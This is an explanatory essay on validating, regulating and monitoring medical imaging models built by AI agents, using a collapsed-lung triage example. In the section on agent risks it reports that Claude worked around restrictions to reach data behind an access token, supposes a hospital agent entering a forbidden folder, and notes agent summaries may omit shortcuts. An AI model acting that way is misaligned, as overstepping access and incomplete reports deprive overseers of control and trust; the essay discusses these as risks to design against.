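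A silent trial can't show whether doctors would follow the model's advice or whether patients would benefit. The strongest evidence on these questions comes from randomised trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of one such trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Random assignment makes it much easier to attribute differences between the groups' results to the AI.

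Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, without more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial provides far better evidence than any benchmark could about the third step, from accuracy to what doctors do.

The evidence on patients' health is less certain. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. If about two in 1,000 women develop one, each half of the trial would have only about 100 cases, and a 12% difference would be about a dozen women. A reduction would probably be good for patients, because these are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. Showing that a model saves lives would take an even larger or longer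 trial.

The trial tested the Swedish system, which people built, rather than its developers' general ability to build others. Similarly, a successful trial of one agent-built model would be good evidence for that model, but it would not cover a different model that the agent could build from the same request the next day.

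## What must happen before an agent-built pipeline is used on patients?

An agent-built model needs the same staged testing as any other diagnostic software before it affects patients, and a good benchmark score is at most a reason to begin that testing. US and EU device rules can handle a fixed model built by an agent, because they apply to the product regardless of who wrote the code. They are poorly suited to an agent that keeps rebuilding models inside a hospital. No regulator appears to have published rules specifically for medical software written by agents.

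### From the benchmark to the ward

Suppose an agent has built a model that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the model has done well on a public benchmark. A hospital wants to use it to move urgent X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. The hospital takes 80 chest X-rays a day, of which four show a collapsed lung. The model finds 85% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 90% of the other X-rays. (All of these figures are invented.)

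The hospital first needs a record of how the agent built the model. AMID already delivers an audit trail with its code and weights. A hospital would also want the version and licence of each dataset, the version of the language model, the instructions it received, and the number of models the agent tried before choosing this one. An engineer could then look for problems that don't affect the score, such as a licence that forbids clinical use. The scaffold should write the record automatically, because an agent's own summary may leave out a shortcut it took. Agents have an advantage over human engineers here, because software can log every command an agent runs and few engineers document their work so fully.

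The next step is local validation, in which the hospital runs the frozen model on its own past X-rays. This shows how the model copes with local scanners, patients and treatment habits, any of which can lower its performance. The number of cases matters a lot. To measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points either way, the hospital needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

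A hospital that takes four X-rays a day showing a collapsed lung would need seven weeks to collect enough of them to test the model. Radiologists have to confirm the diagnoses, and the hospital should score patients without a chest drain separately. If staff adjust the model's threshold, they should use other cases to do it, or the test will overstate the model's performance.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on new patients but their doctors don't see its results. Live images can arrive rotated or duplicated, and the model may crash or return nothing. Benchmark datasets rarely contain these problems because someone has already cleaned the files. The trial also shows how much work the model would create. It would flag about 11 X-rays a day, of which three or four would show a collapsed lung. If radiologists already read urgent X-rays within 20 minutes and the model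 takes 30, its flags would come too late to help, even if they were accurate.

A silent trial needs a rule for what happens when the model finds a collapsed lung that the doctors missed. One option is for a radiologist outside the treating team to review disagreements every day and report any missed case. Those reports would let the model influence care, which a silent trial is meant to prevent, but it would be hard to justify leaving a treatable patient untreated to keep the data clean.

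If the results hold up, one department can start using the flags while radiologists continue to read every X-ray. This stage tests how radiologists respond to the flags. They may read unflagged X-rays too casually, or start ignoring flags after too many false alarms. To measure this, they could record their own reading of a sample of X-rays before seeing the model's result.

The new queue can also harm the patients the model misses. The model would fail to flag about four collapsed lungs a week, and those X-rays would wait behind about eight false alarms a day. The hospital therefore has to track waiting times for missed cases as well as flagged ones. A benchmark scores each image separately, so it can't measure this effect.

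The hospital should agree on its monitoring and withdrawal rules before wider use begins. In a typical month it sees 120 collapsed lungs, and the model should find about 102. Suppose staff investigate whenever the model finds 94 or fewer. If the model's performance hadn't changed, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. If sensitivity fell from 85% to 75%, it would trigger an investigation in roughly four out of five months. Staff can spot some problems sooner by tracking the daily share of X-rays the model flags. This share can be measured without confirmed diagnoses and could jump as soon as a new scanner arrives.

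A withdrawal rule should name a person who can switch the model off without waiting for a committee. Once the model is off, the X-rays return to their normal order, and staff recheck those it handled after the fault began.

### A frozen model and an agent that keeps retraining

The evidence from the silent trial remains useful until people replace the frozen model, as long as the patients and equipment don't change much. An agent that keeps retraining produces, each time, a new model that the trial did not test.

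A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get permission for specific planned changes in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA kept these three parts in the current version, issued in August 2025.

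The examples in the 2024 version show how narrow these plans are:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Two more smartphones that meet the camera specification | A thermal camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
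| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients at certain sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the feeding-tube example, the manufacturer already has the X-rays, and the new function performs as well as the old one. An agent told to make the product more useful could easily add such a function, but the manufacturer could not legally sell the result without going back to FDA.

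The FDA separates manual updates, which need some human input or review, from automatic ones, which software carries out alone. It will consider plans for automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and suggests guardrails to limit their range. An update would probably count as manual if an agent retrained a model and then waited for a person's approval, but it would be automatic if the agent also installed the new version without that approval.

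An agent that is free to redesign the model would be hard to cover with either kind of plan. FDA recommends that a plan list a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and give a reason for each change to the network's architecture. The manufacturer can't write that list beforehand if the agent searches through many designs. It could restrict the agent to one network, one data source and one fixed test, but an ordinary script could then do most of the agent's work.

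Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a version will pass by luck. Suppose the agent tries 20 new versions, none of them truly better than the current one, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The hospital can cut this to about 1% by using new cases to retest any version that passes, but collecting enough cases takes seven weeks. This limits how often the hospital could safely retrain, however fast the agent works.

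Retraining can also feed the model's mistakes back into its training data. If doctors look harder at the X-rays the model flags, they will find more of the subtle collapsed lungs in those and fewer in the rest. The cases that both the model and the doctors miss are then labeled healthy in the next version's training data. Having radiologists carefully read a random sample of X-rays without the model's output would reduce this bias, but it would take more of their time.

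Finally, if 20 hospitals each let an agent adapt the model, they will soon have 20 different versions, and a fault found in one may or may not exist in the others. The FDA allows a plan to include local adaptations, but wants the manufacturer to describe the local conditions that justify them. The language model behind the agent may also change, and the same instructions could then produce different code.

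### US and EU rules

In the US, software intended to diagnose disease is generally a medical device. The law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images, so a company would need the FDA's permission to sell the collapsed-lung model. Companies usually get permission by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but the riskiest devices need a fuller review. The rules are less clear for a hospital that builds a model only for its own patients.

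FDA's standard for test data is stricter than that of most benchmarks. The data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites. FDA also uses "tuning data" for what machine-learning engineers call validation data, so a "validation score" in an agent's report doesn't mean that anyone has validated the device in the regulatory sense.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires most diagnostic software to undergo review by a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to certify devices. A hospital can make a device for its own use without that review if it meets certain conditions, which include having a quality system and justifying its claim that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital with an agent might find it much easier to build a model than to meet these conditions.

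The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's review. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act also has a rough equivalent of the US change plan. If a system continues to learn, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment do not require a new one.

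None of these rules depends on whether a person or an agent wrote the software. The nearest thing to a rule on agents is an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 on devices that contain generative AI, which includes a section on agentic systems. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions for public comment. FDA's announcement of the paper does not mention software written by agents.

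The collapsed-lung model would probably fall outside that paper's scope. Generative AI wrote its code, but the model itself is an ordinary neural network that turns an X-ray into a probability. If the hospital kept using the agent to retrain the model, a regulator would have better reason to treat the agent as part of the device.

Some of the paper's ideas would suit agents well. Its risk framework accounts for how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). On those two measures, an agent that installs its own updates would rank as far riskier than a frozen model that only reorders a queue. FDA also suggests testing a device on benchmarks and then confirming its performance clinically, an approach loosely inspired by the training of doctors.

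Binding rules may take a while. The paper attracted more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027. RAPS reported in October 2026 that British regulators were also still working on a framework for generative AI.

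### Risks from the agent itself

If the hospital uses a frozen model, the agent's work ends before the model is used on patients. The agent then poses risks only during the building stage, when it may have access to thousands of patient records. An agent that retrains the model keeps that access indefinitely.

Most agents need much less access than a hospital might give them. An agent can work on a copy of the images with names and record numbers removed, on a machine that is not connected to the internet or the live record system. If the agent needs an outside language model, the machine should connect only to that service, and the hospital still has to control what the messages contain. A person should install the finished model, using a password the agent never has.

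Written instructions are not a substitute for these barriers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude has worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, though the company found minimal real-world impact. A hospital agent that has too few X-rays of a rare disease might likewise look for them in a folder it was told to leave alone. If it had a working password, it could do this without bad intent, just to complete its task.

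Confident mistakes are harder to block. Saha and colleagues found that agents that were unsure often chose a plausible but wrong answer instead of expressing doubt. One agent, for example, classed a spreading cancer as "benign". Nothing in the output distinguishes such a guess from a well-founded decision. Asking agents to state their confidence may help a little, but an agent that doesn't notice its mistake will report high confidence in it. It is safer to have a clinician approve every label mapping, which takes minutes because a dataset usually has only a few classes.

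FedAgentBench does not measure how well such safeguards work. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that they simulate no safety checks or regulatory compliance and have no real-time monitoring or way to interrupt the agents. They argue that safety checks would be easy to add because human or automated auditors could step in between phases. The modular design makes that plausible, but the auditors would also have to catch the errors. It would be useful to extend the benchmark by planting a dangerous label mapping and measuring how often the auditor stops it.

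### Who answers for an error?

Suppose the agent labelled some collapsed lungs as healthy in the training data, the model misses a patient's collapsed lung, and the patient dies while the X-ray waits in the queue. The company that sold the model should have checked the labels. The hospital might have found the weakness in local validation. A clinician who saw the patient struggling to breathe could have asked for an urgent reading. A court could find one or more of them at fault.

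US device makers have to review, approve and document design changes, whoever or whatever proposed them. In its discussion paper, FDA takes a similar position on devices built on another firm's AI model. That firm could file technical details with the agency, but the device's sponsor would still have to prove the device safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). By the same logic, a company would remain responsible to FDA for a faulty training script written by a supplier's agent.

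The law on compensation is less settled. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, which affects whether a patient has to prove that the developer was careless. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to apply it. Under it, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care, and a party that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. A hospital whose agent retrains a purchased model might therefore take on the developer's liability, though courts have yet to decide such a case.

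A hospital that uses an agent to build its own model is both the developer and the user, so there is no seller to share the blame if the model fails. The agent supplier's contract may exclude medical uses.

Clinicians could face criticism for following a wrong flag or for ignoring a right one, and they can't inspect the training data. It would be unfair to make them the main safeguard against an error that only the developer or the hospital could have found. A written agreement can at least settle in advance who checks the labels, who watches the monthly figures and who tells patients about a fault.

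### Places without engineers

The case for agents is strongest in hospitals that would otherwise have no model or no specialist, as in many of the rural and poorer hospitals that Saha and colleagues have in mind. If a clinic has no radiologist at night, a model's reading should be compared with a tired junior doctor's, or with no reading until morning. A model that would add little in a teaching hospital could save lives in such a clinic. Waiting for perfect evidence also harms some patients, and they don't appear in any error report.

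The same clinics are the least able to check a model. An agent can write the code in place of an engineer, but these clinics also lack people who would notice errors in it. A clinic that sees four collapsed lungs a month would need about four years to collect the 196 cases for local validation, and 30 months to collect the 120 that the larger hospital uses for one monthly check. It may also have nobody to confirm the diagnoses. A false alarm can do more harm there too, because putting a drain into a healthy patient's chest is dangerous and there is no specialist to question the decision.

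Thirty clinics that each see four collapsed lungs a month could share this work. Together they would see 120, enough for a regional hospital to run the monthly check for all of them. The hospital could validate one frozen model for the group and keep the authority to withdraw it. A faulty scanner at one clinic may not show up in the pooled figures, so each clinic would still need simple checks, such as tracking the share of X-rays flagged each week. An agent could write the software for those checks, which is a safer first job than writing the diagnostic model. Clinics would give up having a model tailored to each of them, but four cases a month is too little data to tailor one well.
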